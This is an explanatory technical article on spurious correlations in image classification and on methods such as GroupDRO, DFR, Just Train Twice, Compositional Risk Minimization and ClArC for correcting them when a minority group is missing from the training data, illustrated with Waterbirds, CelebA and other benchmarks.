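# Data augmentation for correcting spurious correlations when a minority group is absent

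## Spurious correlations, groups and what it means for a group to be absent

A spurious correlation is a link in the training data between the label and a feature that does not determine the label. A classifier that relies on this link gives right answers for the wrong reason and fails on images where the link does not hold. Examples include a classifier that identified horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays. Delzer and Bender (2026) collect such cases in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* and note that several research communities study the same failure under different names. These include "shortcut learning" and the "Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but relied on cues unrelated to the sums.

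Most corrections give more weight to the few training examples that break the correlation. When the training set has no such examples, someone has to infer what they would look like or make them. Data augmentation, which adds altered or artificial examples to a training set, is one way to make them.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced what has become the standard test case. A classifier has to label photographs of birds as landbirds or waterbirds. The core feature, meaning the property that determines the correct label, is the bird itself, including its shape, bill and plumage. The background is a confounder. It correlates with the label in the training data, because most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, but it doesn't determine the label. A duck photographed in a forest should still be labeled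 a waterbird.

A group is the set of all examples that share a class and a value of the confounder, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are the majority groups because they follow the correlation, while landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups. A group label records both the class and the confounder value of an image. Ordinary datasets have only class labels, so group labels usually take extra work to obtain.

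### Why training settles on the background

The usual way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which looks for the parameters that minimize the average loss over all training examples. If 980 of 1,000 training images follow the correlation, the rule "water means waterbird" gets those 980 right, and the 20 exceptions contribute little to the average.

A rule based on the bird's shape would get all 1,000 right, so that objective does not itself favor the background. The preference arises because neural networks tend to learn simple cues such as color, texture and brightness, which are easier to fit than complex ones. This tendency is known as simplicity bias. The 20 exceptions should discourage a rule based on the background, but a large network can memorize them. Sagawa and colleagues observed this. Their ERM network classified every training image correctly, including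 all the waterbirds on land, and averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images, but only 60.0% on its worst group. When they penalized large weights strongly enough to prevent memorization, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% on the test, while its average test accuracy was 95.7%.

Accuracy in the worst group seems to depend on how simple the confounder is. Delzer and Bender trained small networks from scratch on datasets in which 98% of images followed the correlation. Worst-group accuracy fell to 1.8% when the confounder was background brightness, but only to 38.2% when it was whether a celebrity was male or female, which a network has to infer from beard, hairstyle, chin and makeup. The two tasks also differ in their core features, so the comparison is only suggestive.

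Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem, because the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and have the same correlation. The background-brightness network scored 97.5% on its validation images but 51.1% on a test set with equal numbers from each group. A rule that used only the background would have scored about 98% and 50%.

### Measuring accuracy by group

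Two measures avoid this. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Average group accuracy is the unweighted mean of the accuracies on all groups, so a group of ten images counts as much as a group of ten thousand.

Suppose a bird classifier correctly labels 98% of landbirds on land, 40% of landbirds on water, 20% of waterbirds on land and 96% of waterbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy is 20%, and its average group accuracy is (98 + 40 + 20 + 96) / 4 = 63.5%. If these groups make up 49%, 1%, 1% and 49% of the test images, its ordinary accuracy is 0.49 × 98 + 0.01 × 40 + 0.01 × 20 + 0.49 × 96, or about 95.7%.

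It helps to read average group accuracy and worst-group accuracy together. A classifier that relies only on the background scores 100%, 0%, 0% and 100% on the four groups. Its average is 50%, the same as random guessing, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. One correction that Delzer and Bender applied to a hair-color classifier raised average group accuracy from 72.7% to 73.1% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%. The "average accuracy" in a paper is not always unweighted. The 97.3% reported by Sagawa and colleagues weights each group by its share of the training data, so the majority groups dominate it. Whichever measure is used, the test set needs images from all four groups, including any that are absent from the training set.

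By this measure, the problem persists in larger models. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect cancer in tissue images, with the hospital of origin as the confounder. A network trained from scratch reached an average group accuracy of 55.3%. A classifier built on UNI, a foundation model for pathology images, reached 70.6%, which is still far from reliable.

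### From a scarce group to an empty one

The table shows possible makeups of a 1,000-image training set as the number of exceptions falls to zero. "Aligned" is the share of images that follow the correlation, and the coefficient is the ordinary correlation between class and background.

| Case | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water | Aligned | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
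| Scarce groups | 490 | 10 | 10 | 490 | 98% | 0.96 |
| One group absent | 490 | 10 | 0 | 500 | 99% | 0.98 |
| One group absent, landbirds balanced | 250 | 250 | 0 | 500 | 75% | 0.58 |
| Perfect correlation | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 100% | 1.00 |

When groups are scarce, the training set still has ten waterbirds on land. A method can give these images more weight, though they may be too few to represent all such birds. When one group is absent, the training set has no waterbirds on land, but its landbirds on water still show that a water background does not always mean a waterbird. When the correlation is perfect, both minority groups are absent and the background predicts every training label.

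In the third row, a group is empty even though the correlation is not strong. Only 75% of the images are aligned and the coefficient is 0.58, yet the training set has no waterbirds on land. Someone who looked only at the coefficient would think this was the mildest case in the table.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give a formula that locates the trouble. Write y for the class, c for the core feature and a for the confounder. The probability of a class given an image then splits into three factors:

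P(y | image) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the bird, the second is the contribution of the background, and the third is how common the class is. The second factor equals 1 when background and class are unrelated. When waterbirds and water backgrounds are correlated, the factor for the label "waterbird" is above 1 over water and below 1 over land. If the training set has no waterbirds on land, the factor is zero there, so a model that reproduced the training frequencies exactly would never answer "waterbird" for a bird on land, no matter how much the bird looked like a waterbird.

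Perfect correlation also makes it impossible to tell from the images and labels alone which feature is core and which is the confounder, so that information has to come from outside the dataset. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment. If the task were to classify backgrounds instead of birds, the 500 landbirds on land and the 500 waterbirds on water would keep the same images and the same labels 0 and 1, but the background would now be the core feature and the bird the confounder.

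In Liu and colleagues' experiments, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 46.4% on a version of the bird dataset with perfect correlation, compared with 64.9% when 5% of images broke the pattern. Since 46.4% is well above zero, the network must have used the bird to some extent, even without exceptions to learn from. To estimate the highest accuracy achievable, they also trained and tested a network on birds with the background removed. It reached 83.0%, so a good part of the remaining error is not due to the confounder.

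### Percentages and coefficients

Papers state the strength of the bias in different units, and the numbers look alike. When both classes are equally large and both confounder values equally common, the conversion is simple. Code class and background each as +1 or −1. Their product is +1 for an aligned image and −1 for any other, so with an aligned share p the correlation coefficient is

r = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and in reverse p = (1 + r) / 2.

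An aligned share of 98% is thus a coefficient of 0.96. Delzer and Bender report the aligned share, while Bender and colleagues set a "correlation parameter" of 0.96. The uncorrected classifiers have identical average group accuracies in the two papers on several datasets, which is consistent with the two numbers describing the same bias. *Simple Disentanglement of Style and Content in Visual Representations* (2023) uses a probability, where 0.5 means no correlation and 1.0 is the extreme case. Among 1,000 images, 0.96 means 40 exceptions if it is a share and 20 if it is a coefficient, so mistaking one for the other doubles or halves the apparent number of exceptions.

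The shortcut fails when the groups are lopsided. For four counts n1 to n4, in the order of the table's columns, the general formula is

r = (n1·n4 − n2·n3) / √[(n1 + n2)(n3 + n4)(n1 + n3)(n2 + n4)].

*Discover and Cure* (2023) reports that the original bird dataset has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The background matches the bird type in about 95% of these images. Doubling that share and subtracting one gives an estimated correlation of 0.90 between bird type and background, slightly above the true coefficient of 0.87.

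### How groups go missing

A watermark is the simplest cause of an absent group. If one archive watermarks its pictures and happens to supply only horses, the training set will contain horses with and without a watermark and other animals without one, but the group of other animals with a watermark will be absent.

A less trivial example comes from medicine. Delzer and Bender imagine one hospital that mainly does preventive examinations, and so sends mostly healthy tissue, and another that specializes in breast cancer. Each stains its slides a little differently, so color identifies the hospital. In an extreme version of this example, the first hospital sends only healthy tissue. If the second sends both kinds, the absent group is cancer tissue with the first hospital's stain. If the second sends only cancer tissue, color and diagnosis are perfectly correlated. This can happen without any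 mistake in data collection, and a test set from the same two hospitals would not reveal the problem.

A group can also be empty because the data are split into so many groups. In the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, the image dataset NICO++ has 60 classes and 6 values of the confounder, which makes 360 possible groups. The 62,657 training images average 174 per group, but at least one group has none.

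A confounder value can also be missing from every class, as when all test animals stand beside an object that appears in no training image. Yang and colleagues call the general problem attribute generalization. In the cases that matter most here, each background appears in training, but not with every class.

### The datasets

Seven datasets recur in the experiments:

- Waterbirds is the bird dataset described above. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto land and water scenes from another, for 4,795 training images in all.
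- CelebA consists of 202,599 celebrity faces with 40 yes-or-no annotations. In one task the class is blond hair and the confounder is sex, with blond men the smallest group; in another the class is smiling and the confounder is the opacity of an added watermark.
- MetaShift has photographs of cats and dogs with objects or scenes as confounder. Versions differ: in that of Yang and colleagues the smallest group has 196 images, whereas *Discover and Cure* pairs cats with sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, then tests both beside shelves.
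- Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer metastases, and the confounder is the hospital, visible as a pink or purple cast.
- Squares is synthetic. The class is whether a small square is dark or bright, and the confounder is the brightness of the background.
- Follicles has 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, which are either primordial or growing. Layers of cells determine the class, but size correlates with it naturally: 776 small and 155 large primordial follicles, 117 small and 459 large growing ones.
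- SpuCo Animals comes from the large photograph collection ImageNet. As the documentation of SpuCo explains, it has landbirds and waterbirds on land and water, and small and big dogs indoors and outdoors. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) reports 80.3% average accuracy for ERM on it, and 8.3% in the worst group.

### Diffusion models and generated examples

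Making new training images requires a generator, a model that produces or edits examples. Generators are now usually diffusion models. To train one, a developer adds varying amounts of random noise to real images and trains a network to predict the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps until an image remains. A text-to-image model also gives the network a written description at each step. Because it was trained on captioned pictures, it can turn "a duck in a bamboo forest" into a picture, sometimes even when few or no training pictures showed that combination. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) used this method to make about 152,000 images of dogs on chosen backgrounds, with a captioning model to filter out unsuitable ones.

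The process can also start from a real photograph with some noise added, which preserves much of the original. This can produce a counterfactual, a version of a real example changed just enough to alter one feature or flip the classifier's decision. In a false counterfactual, the decision flips although the core feature has not changed, as when a photograph of a duck on a lake is changed to show the duck on grass and the classifier's prediction changes to "landbird". The person or model that judges whether the bird is still a duck is called the teacher.

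## Why reweighting fails when a group is empty

Importance weighting is the simplest correction for a training set in which some groups are rare. It multiplies the loss on each example by a weight, so that mistakes on rare examples cost more. For groups, the weight is

w(y, a) = p_target(y, a) / p_train(y, a)

As before, y is the class and a is the confounder; p_train is the group's share of the training set, and p_target is the share it should have.

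In the earlier example with scarce groups, each majority group has 490 images and each minority group has 10. If all four groups should count equally, each target share is 0.25. The weight is 0.25 / 0.49, or about 0.51, for the majority groups and 0.25 / 0.01 = 25 for the minority groups. The ten waterbirds on land have a total weight of 250, the same as the 490 waterbirds on water, and the weighted correlation between bird and background is zero.

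If waterbirds on land are absent from the training data, their weight is 0.25 / 0, which is undefined. Picking a large weight by hand would not help, because a weight multiplies the losses on a group's images and this group has no images. Byrd and Lipton (2018) note in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that importance weighting requires the training and target data to share support, meaning that every kind of example in the target data must have some chance of appearing in the training data.

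Adjusting the weights of the other three groups does not remove the correlation either. The numerator of the correlation coefficient is n1·n4 − n2·n3, where n3 stands for the waterbirds on land. With n3 = 0 it becomes n1·n4, which is positive as long as landbirds on land and waterbirds on water both have nonzero weight. Giving the three groups equal weight lowers the coefficient only from 0.98 to 0.5. If landbirds on water are missing too, the correlation is perfect and the coefficient is 1 whatever the weights.

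### Large weights on a few examples

Ten real examples are enough to compute the group's weight, but a weight of 25 may still have little effect. Weights matter when a classifier has to make some errors, because they determine which errors add least to the total loss. But once a large network has memorized an image, its loss on that image is close to zero, and multiplying it by 25 still leaves it close to zero.

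Byrd and Lipton observed this when training a network to tell cats from dogs, with weight ratios of up to 256 to 1 between the classes. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the network labeled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear effect. An L2 penalty, which discourages large network parameters, restored part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. The weights were applied to classes rather than groups, but the same reasoning applies to groups. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a theoretical account of this fading, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) confirmed the fading in new experiments.

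Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that the network memorizes the exceptions instead of learning to recognize the birds because relying on the confounder can leave fewer images to memorize. Suppose the background is clear in all 1,000 images, but the bird is too small or blurred to identify in 5% of them. A network that relies on the background has to memorize the 20 exceptions, while one that relies on the bird has to memorize about 50 unclear images. Training tends toward the solution with less to memorize, and weighting doesn't change how many images each solution has to memorize.

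One experiment on CelebA hair color weighted each group in inverse proportion to its size and varied the width of the network. The narrowest network could not fit all the training images and had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. Networks wide enough to fit them all had worst-group accuracies below 40%.

Subsampling, which keeps the smallest group whole and deletes images from every other group until they are the same size, worked better. Of the 40 images that remain in the example, the background is now misleading in 20 and the bird is unclear in only about two, so a model that relies on the bird has less to memorize. On CelebA, a large network trained on the remaining 3.4% of the images reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%. If a group is absent, however, the smallest group has size zero, so subsampling deletes the entire training set.

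### GroupDRO: no loss to respond to

Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) uses weights that change with the losses during training. Sagawa and colleagues studied it in the 2019 paper that introduced Waterbirds. Unlike ERM, GroupDRO minimizes the average loss in the worst group:

minimize over θ the maximum over g of L_g(θ), where L_g(θ) = (sum of the losses in group g) / n_g

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and n_g for the number of images in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and repeats four steps:

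1. Estimate the loss L_g from training images of the group.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η·L_g), where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Change the network's parameters to reduce the sum of q_g·L_g.

Suppose all four weights start at 0.25, the losses are 0.1, 1.5, 2.0 and 0.1, and η is 0.5. After one round the weights are about 0.15, 0.31, 0.39 and 0.15, so the two minority groups have more influence on the next update.

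GroupDRO needs strong regularization, meaning limits on how closely the network can fit its training data. If the network fits every training image, the loss is near zero in every group, so no group has a noticeably higher loss. With standard settings, GroupDRO had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA, the same as ERM. A much stronger L2 penalty raised it to 86.7%, and stopping training early raised it to 88.3%.

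Models still tended to do worse on new images from small groups than on training images from those groups. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant to tune. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land in the original dataset and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

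When a group is absent, step 1 has no images for it. The group's average loss is 0/0, so step 2 has no value for L_g, and the adjustment also divides by zero. Setting the loss to zero would be counterproductive, because the absent group's weight would stay the same in step 2 while the others grew. Its share would shrink toward zero, as it would for a group the classifier already fit perfectly.

If a developer runs GroupDRO on the three remaining groups, a classifier could still label every bird on land a landbird and use the bird's shape only over water. It could do this without making an error in any of the three groups, so the worst-group loss would not penalize it.

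### Deep Feature Reweighting: no balanced set

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of a network. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first train the whole network with ERM. They then replace the last layer, which combines the network's internal features into a decision, with one trained on a small dataset with groups of equal size. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA.

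DFR works because the earlier layers often learn the core feature even when the last layer relies too much on the confounder. This can happen without any minority examples. Kirichenko and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained network on a version of Waterbirds with perfect correlation. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. But in another experiment, the confounder was a simple handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. When the correlation was perfect, a network trained from scratch did not learn the vehicles well enough for a new last layer to separate them accurately.

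A network can still learn useful features when a group is absent, but the balanced set that DFR needs can't be built. Kirichenko and colleagues keep every image of the smallest group and draw the same number from each of the others, so the smallest group limits the size of the set. Delzer and Bender split 1,000 images into 800 for training and 200 for validation, which gave each minority group 8 training images and 2 validation images. A balanced set would therefore have 32 images if drawn from the training data, or 8 if drawn from the validation data. If a group is absent, the number drawn from every group is zero and the set is empty. Delzer and Bender note that neither DFR nor GroupDRO can be applied under perfect correlation.

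The balanced set can come from outside the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues used validation images for their main results. DFR becomes possible again if someone can collect even a small number of images of waterbirds on land after training, although the new last layer may not generalize from very few images.

### Just Train Twice: no errors to find

GroupDRO needs a group label for every training image. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, instead use a first model's mistakes to find the exceptions. They train this model with ERM for a limited time and collect the training images it misclassifies in an error set E. They then train a second model to minimize

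λ × (sum of the losses in E) + (sum of the losses outside E)

where λ is the extra weight on the errors. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%.

The error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but they made up only 19.1% of the set. When Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Accuracy apparently depends on which groups the set contains rather than which images.

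If the training set contains no waterbirds on land, the first model cannot misclassify any. The error set may still contain landbirds on water, and upweighting those weakens the rule that water means waterbird, but not the rule that land means landbird. If the correlation is perfect, a first model that relies only on the background makes no training errors, so the error set is empty and the second training run is ordinary ERM. Stopping the first model earlier might produce some errors, but they would be images that are difficult for other reasons, and all of them would follow the correlation.

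### Methods that need no group labels

Just Train Twice still uses group labels on validation images to choose settings such as λ. Choosing these settings by average accuracy instead gave a worst-group accuracy of only 62.5% on Waterbirds. Newer methods try to find the exceptions without any group labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) looks for images that a fully trained network has memorized and gives them more weight in a second round of training. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true group labels were available. Because the method relies on memorized training images, it cannot find exceptions when the training set contains none.

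*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses each image's position in the network's feature space to find exceptions to the correlation. In a simplified version of the paper's model, without noise, each image has two coordinates, one for the background (+2 for water, −2 for land) and one for the bird (+1 for waterbird, −1 for landbird). If 98% of images follow the correlation, the average waterbird is at (1.92, 1) and the average landbird at (−1.92, −1). A waterbird on land is at (−2, 1). Its squared distance is 15.4 from the waterbird average but only 4.0 from the landbird average, which marks it as an exception.

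Li and colleagues then average the exceptions and the other waterbirds separately and take the midpoint of the two averages. The midpoint of (−2, 1) and (2, 1) is (0, 1), which removes the background component and keeps the bird component. They learn a transformation that moves the features of every image toward the corrected average of its class, then retrain the classifier on the transformed features.

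If a class has no exceptions, it has no second average, and the method leaves that class out when it learns the transformation. Li and colleagues attribute such cases to a confounder too weak to separate the groups, but perfect correlation has the same effect, so the strongest possible bias can be mistaken for no bias. When only the landbirds have a corrected average, the transformation can also reach zero loss by moving every image to that point, which erases the bird along with the background.

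Another approach selects a small part of the training set. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) train one model to rely on the confounder and a second to learn what the first missed. They score each image by its average loss during the training of each model, which estimates with little computation how much memorization the image requires. A high loss in the first model suggests that the image breaks the correlation. The algorithm selects these images first and fills the remaining places according to how difficult the core feature is.

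An ordinary classifier trained on 10% of the Waterbirds training images reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for class-balanced ERM on the full set. That 10% is about 480 images, and the original dataset has 240 images that break the correlation between bird type and background, enough to make up half the subset. If the correlation were perfect, the clustering step could still return a group of high-loss images, but none of them would break the correlation.

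### Missing labels and missing examples

The methods above differ widely in the labels they use, but all of them need minority examples, even those that need no group labels.

| Method | Group labels used | Where minority examples are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | All training images | Training set |
| GroupDRO | All training and validation images | Training and validation sets |
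| DFR | Images for the balanced set | Balanced set |
| Just Train Twice | Validation images | Training and validation sets |
| *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* | None | Training set |
| Li and colleagues | None for training | Training set |
| Fazla and Hashemi | None | Training set |

Missing labels can be added later, either by a person who notes the background of each photograph or by software that estimates the labels. Delzer and Bender used Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters images by the regions that influenced the classifier's decision, but it performed poorly when minority groups were very small. If the training set has no waterbirds on land, labeling every image only confirms that there are none.

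In the two-hospital example, group labels may take almost no effort to obtain, because records usually show where each tissue slide came from. But one hospital sent only healthy tissue, and the labels don't show what cancer looks like with that hospital's stain.

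## Extrapolating from the groups that remain

The other three groups contain some of this information. Healthy tissue from both hospitals shows how the stains differ, and cancer tissue from the second hospital shows what cancer looks like with that hospital's stain. If changing the stain affects healthy and cancerous tissue in the same way, these groups are enough to work out the fourth. Two approaches use this reasoning without producing new images. Compositional Risk Minimization (CRM) applies it to a classifier's scores, and a family of methods called ClArC applies it to a network's internal features.

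### The additive energy assumption

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (CRM; Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) studies how classifiers handle combinations of attributes that are missing from the training data, when each attribute appears there in other combinations. In the bird example, the attributes are the class y and the background a. CRM assumes that the distribution of images within each group is the same in training and in use, and that only the group frequencies change.

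It also assumes that the probability of an image x within its group has the form

p(x | y, a) = exp(−E₁(x, y) − E₂(x, a)) / Z(y, a)

E₁ is an "energy", a number that is low when the image fits the class and high when it does not. E₂ does the same for the background, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. An image is likely only if both energies are low, so the formula expresses a conjunction such as "a waterbird and a land background".

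Each energy can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the whole image, but the formula excludes any term that depends jointly on class and background. The formula could fail if, for example, one hospital's stain concealed a sign of cancer that the other's made visible, because the effect of the stain would then depend on the diagnosis. Nobody can check whether this happens in a group that has no examples.

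To see why three groups are enough, write each group as four digits that stand for waterbird, landbird, water and land, with a 1 for each attribute that applies. This is called one-hot encoding. A landbird on land is [0,1,0,1], a landbird on water is [0,1,1,0] and a waterbird on water is [1,0,1,0]. Then

[0,1,0,1] − [0,1,1,0] + [1,0,1,0] = [1,0,0,1]

The result is a waterbird on land. The first two terms give the difference between land and water, and the third applies it to a waterbird. The coefficients are +1, −1 and +1, which add up to 1. Mahajan and colleagues call the set of all groups that such sums can produce the discrete affine hull of the training groups.

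Energies add up in the same way as the digits, which gives

log p(x | waterbird, land) = log p(x | landbird, land) − log p(x | landbird, water) + log p(x | waterbird, water) + constant

CRM combines logarithms of probabilities, subtracting one of them. Reweighting, by contrast, can only mix the images of the three groups in different proportions, and no such mixture contains a waterbird on land.

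### From energies to a classifier

Learning p(x | y, a) directly would require Z, which is an integral over all possible images and usually impossible to compute. CRM avoids this by training a classifier that predicts the group of an image. For Waterbirds, the network outputs four numbers, which are the energies of the two classes and the two backgrounds. The score of a group is

s(y, a) = −E₁(x, y) − E₂(x, a) + log p_train(y, a) − B(y, a)

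where p_train is the group's share of the training data and B is a learned offset, or bias, that takes the place of log Z. Training adjusts the network and the offsets until the scores predict the correct group as well as possible among the three that have examples.

Two terms have to change before the classifier can recognize the fourth group. The training share of waterbirds on land is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the classifier would never choose this group. CRM therefore replaces all the training shares with a uniform prior, which is 1/4 for each of the four groups. The offset for waterbirds on land is also unusable, because training had no examples from which to learn it. CRM computes a new offset for every group:

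B*(y, a) = log of the average, over all training images, of exp(−E₁(x, y) − E₂(x, a)) / Σ exp(s(y′, a′))

The sum runs over the groups with training examples. If the classifier has learned those groups correctly, this sum is proportional to the probability of the image in the training data. Dividing exp(−E₁ − E₂) by the sum and averaging over training images then gives Z, the total of exp(−E₁ − E₂) over all possible images, up to a factor that is the same for every group. So images from three groups are enough to estimate the constant for the fourth. Images that look most like waterbirds on land contribute most to this average, and if there are few of them, the estimate may be poor.

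To label a bird, CRM computes the probabilities of all four groups and adds those of the two groups in each class. Mahajan and colleagues proved that this gives the best possible classifier for the test data if the energy assumption holds, the trained classifier matches the training distribution exactly, and the prior is correct.

### An example with four Gaussians

Mahajan and colleagues illustrate the method with points in a plane instead of images. Each group is a Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in every direction. The clouds are centered at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), where the first coordinate stands for the class and the second for the confounder. The training data contain equal numbers of points from the first three clouds and none from the last.

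The energy of a point is half its squared distance from the center of the cloud, or (x₁ − y)²/2 + (x₂ − a)²/2, which has one term for each attribute. A test point at (−1, −1), the center of the missing cloud, has an energy of 4 for the group (1, 1) and 2 for each of the groups (−1, 1) and (1, −1). A classifier trained only on these three groups gives them probabilities of 6%, 47% and 47%, so it wrongly predicts class 1, with a total probability of 53%.

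The one-hot sum gives the missing group an energy of 2 − 4 + 2 = 0. When the four groups have equal priors, the missing group receives 78% of the probability and class −1 receives 88% in total, so the prediction is now correct. The offset makes no difference here because the clouds all have the same shape and therefore the same Z, but it matters a great deal with real images.

### Deleting one group from each dataset

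To test CRM, Mahajan and colleagues deleted one group from the training and validation data, left the test data unchanged, and repeated this for every group. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. MultiNLI has sentence pairs that may contradict each other, with negation words as the confounder, while CivilComments has comments that may be toxic, with demographic identity as the confounder. The sixth dataset, NICO++, already lacks 23 of its 360 groups in training, so they deleted those groups from the validation data too.

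They compared CRM with ERM, GroupDRO and two forms of logit adjustment, which corrects a classifier's scores for how often each class occurs with each confounder value. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over the choice of deleted group. The third column of figures gives the result for the better of the two logit adjustments.

| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | Logit adjustment | CRM | GroupDRO, all groups present | CRM, all groups present |
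|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0 | 42.3 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 87.3 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 39.0 | 67.8 | 57.4 | 81.8 | 91.0 | 89.0 |
| MetaShift | 60.5 | 63.8 | 68.2 | 73.4 | 80.7 | 74.7 |
| MultiNLI | 7.5 | 34.3 | 55.0 | 58.7 | 57.0 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.9 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| NICO++ | 35.3 | 36.7 | 35.3 | 40.3 | 33.7 | 39.0 |

(For NICO++, "all groups present" applies only to the validation data.)

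When a group is missing, CRM has the highest accuracy on every dataset, although its lead over logit adjustment on Waterbirds and its lead on NICO++ are within the statistical uncertainty. When all groups are present, GroupDRO is slightly better than CRM on Waterbirds and CelebA and clearly better on MetaShift. But removing a group lowers CRM's accuracy much less, by about 7 points on Waterbirds compared with 45 for GroupDRO.

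These averages include runs in which the deleted group was a majority group. The results for each deleted group vary widely:

| Deleted group | ERM | GroupDRO | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 67.0 | 59.7 | 83.0 |
| Landbirds on water | 28.0 | 11.7 | 73.0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 38.3 | 67.0 | 83.7 |
| Waterbirds on water | 38.7 | 31.0 | 75.0 |
| Women without blond hair | 37.7 | 75.0 | 81.0 |
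| Men without blond hair | 86.7 | 72.7 | 85.0 |
| Blond women | 4.0 | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| Blond men | 27.7 | 51.7 | 88.0 |

GroupDRO reaches 67.0% when waterbirds on land are missing, as in the example used so far, but only 11.7% when landbirds on water are missing. Its average is 42.3%. The gap between GroupDRO and CRM is 17 points in the first case and 61 in the second, even though both groups are minorities.

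Deleting a majority group creates a different problem. Without landbirds on land, every bird on land in the training set is a waterbird, so a model can learn the opposite shortcut. On CelebA, deleting the men without blond hair raised ERM's worst-group accuracy to 86.7%, from 52.0% with all groups present, probably because the only men left were the few blond ones and being male no longer predicted other hair colors. The rows where a minority group was deleted therefore show how a method copes with a missing minority group better than the average does.

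When Mahajan and colleagues kept CRM's learned offsets instead of computing new ones, average worst-group accuracy fell from 78.7% to 55.7% on Waterbirds and from 81.8% to 58.9% on CelebA. It also fell by between 9 and 28 points on the other four datasets, so changing the prior alone is not enough.

On CelebA, replacing the uniform prior with the true group frequencies of the test set raised ordinary accuracy from 91.1% to 94.3% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 81.8% to 34.1%. Blond men are rare in the test set too, so a classifier that uses the true frequencies seldom predicts blond hair for a man. On Waterbirds, the same change lowered worst-group accuracy by only 3.5 points. Choosing a uniform prior means giving every group equal importance and losing some accuracy on the common groups.

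CRM can handle several confounders, with one energy for each. In another CelebA experiment, Mahajan and colleagues added eyeglasses, hats and earrings to hair color and sex, making 32 groups. With one group deleted, CRM averaged 63.2% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 34.3% for the next best method. In all these experiments, every training image had a label for every confounder.

### Removing the confounder from the network's features

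Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) corrects how an already trained network uses the confounder. It needs confounder labels only for a representative sample of one class. The method is meant for artifacts, such as watermarks, that appear in only one of the two classes, so one group was empty in the original experiments.

The first step is to find the direction in which the confounder shifts the network's internal features. Delzer and Bender describe an estimate that divides the covariance between the features and the confounder label by the variance of the label. When the label has only two values, this is the average of the features for examples with the confounder minus the average for examples without it. An older approach trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of features and uses its weights as the direction, but these are more sensitive to noise.

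Both sets must come from the same class. In the earlier two-coordinate model, the background is ±2 and the bird is ±1. If waterbirds on land are absent, land corresponds to the watermark because it occurs in only one class. Landbirds on land are at (−2, −1) and landbirds on water are at (2, −1). Subtracting the second point from the first gives (−4, 0), which involves only the background.

If someone compared all land images with all water images instead, the difference would also reflect the type of bird. With 490 landbirds on land, 10 landbirds on water and 500 waterbirds on water, the difference would be about (−4, −1.96). Removing this direction would put landbirds on land and waterbirds on water in almost the same place, so the correction would erase information about the bird along with the background.

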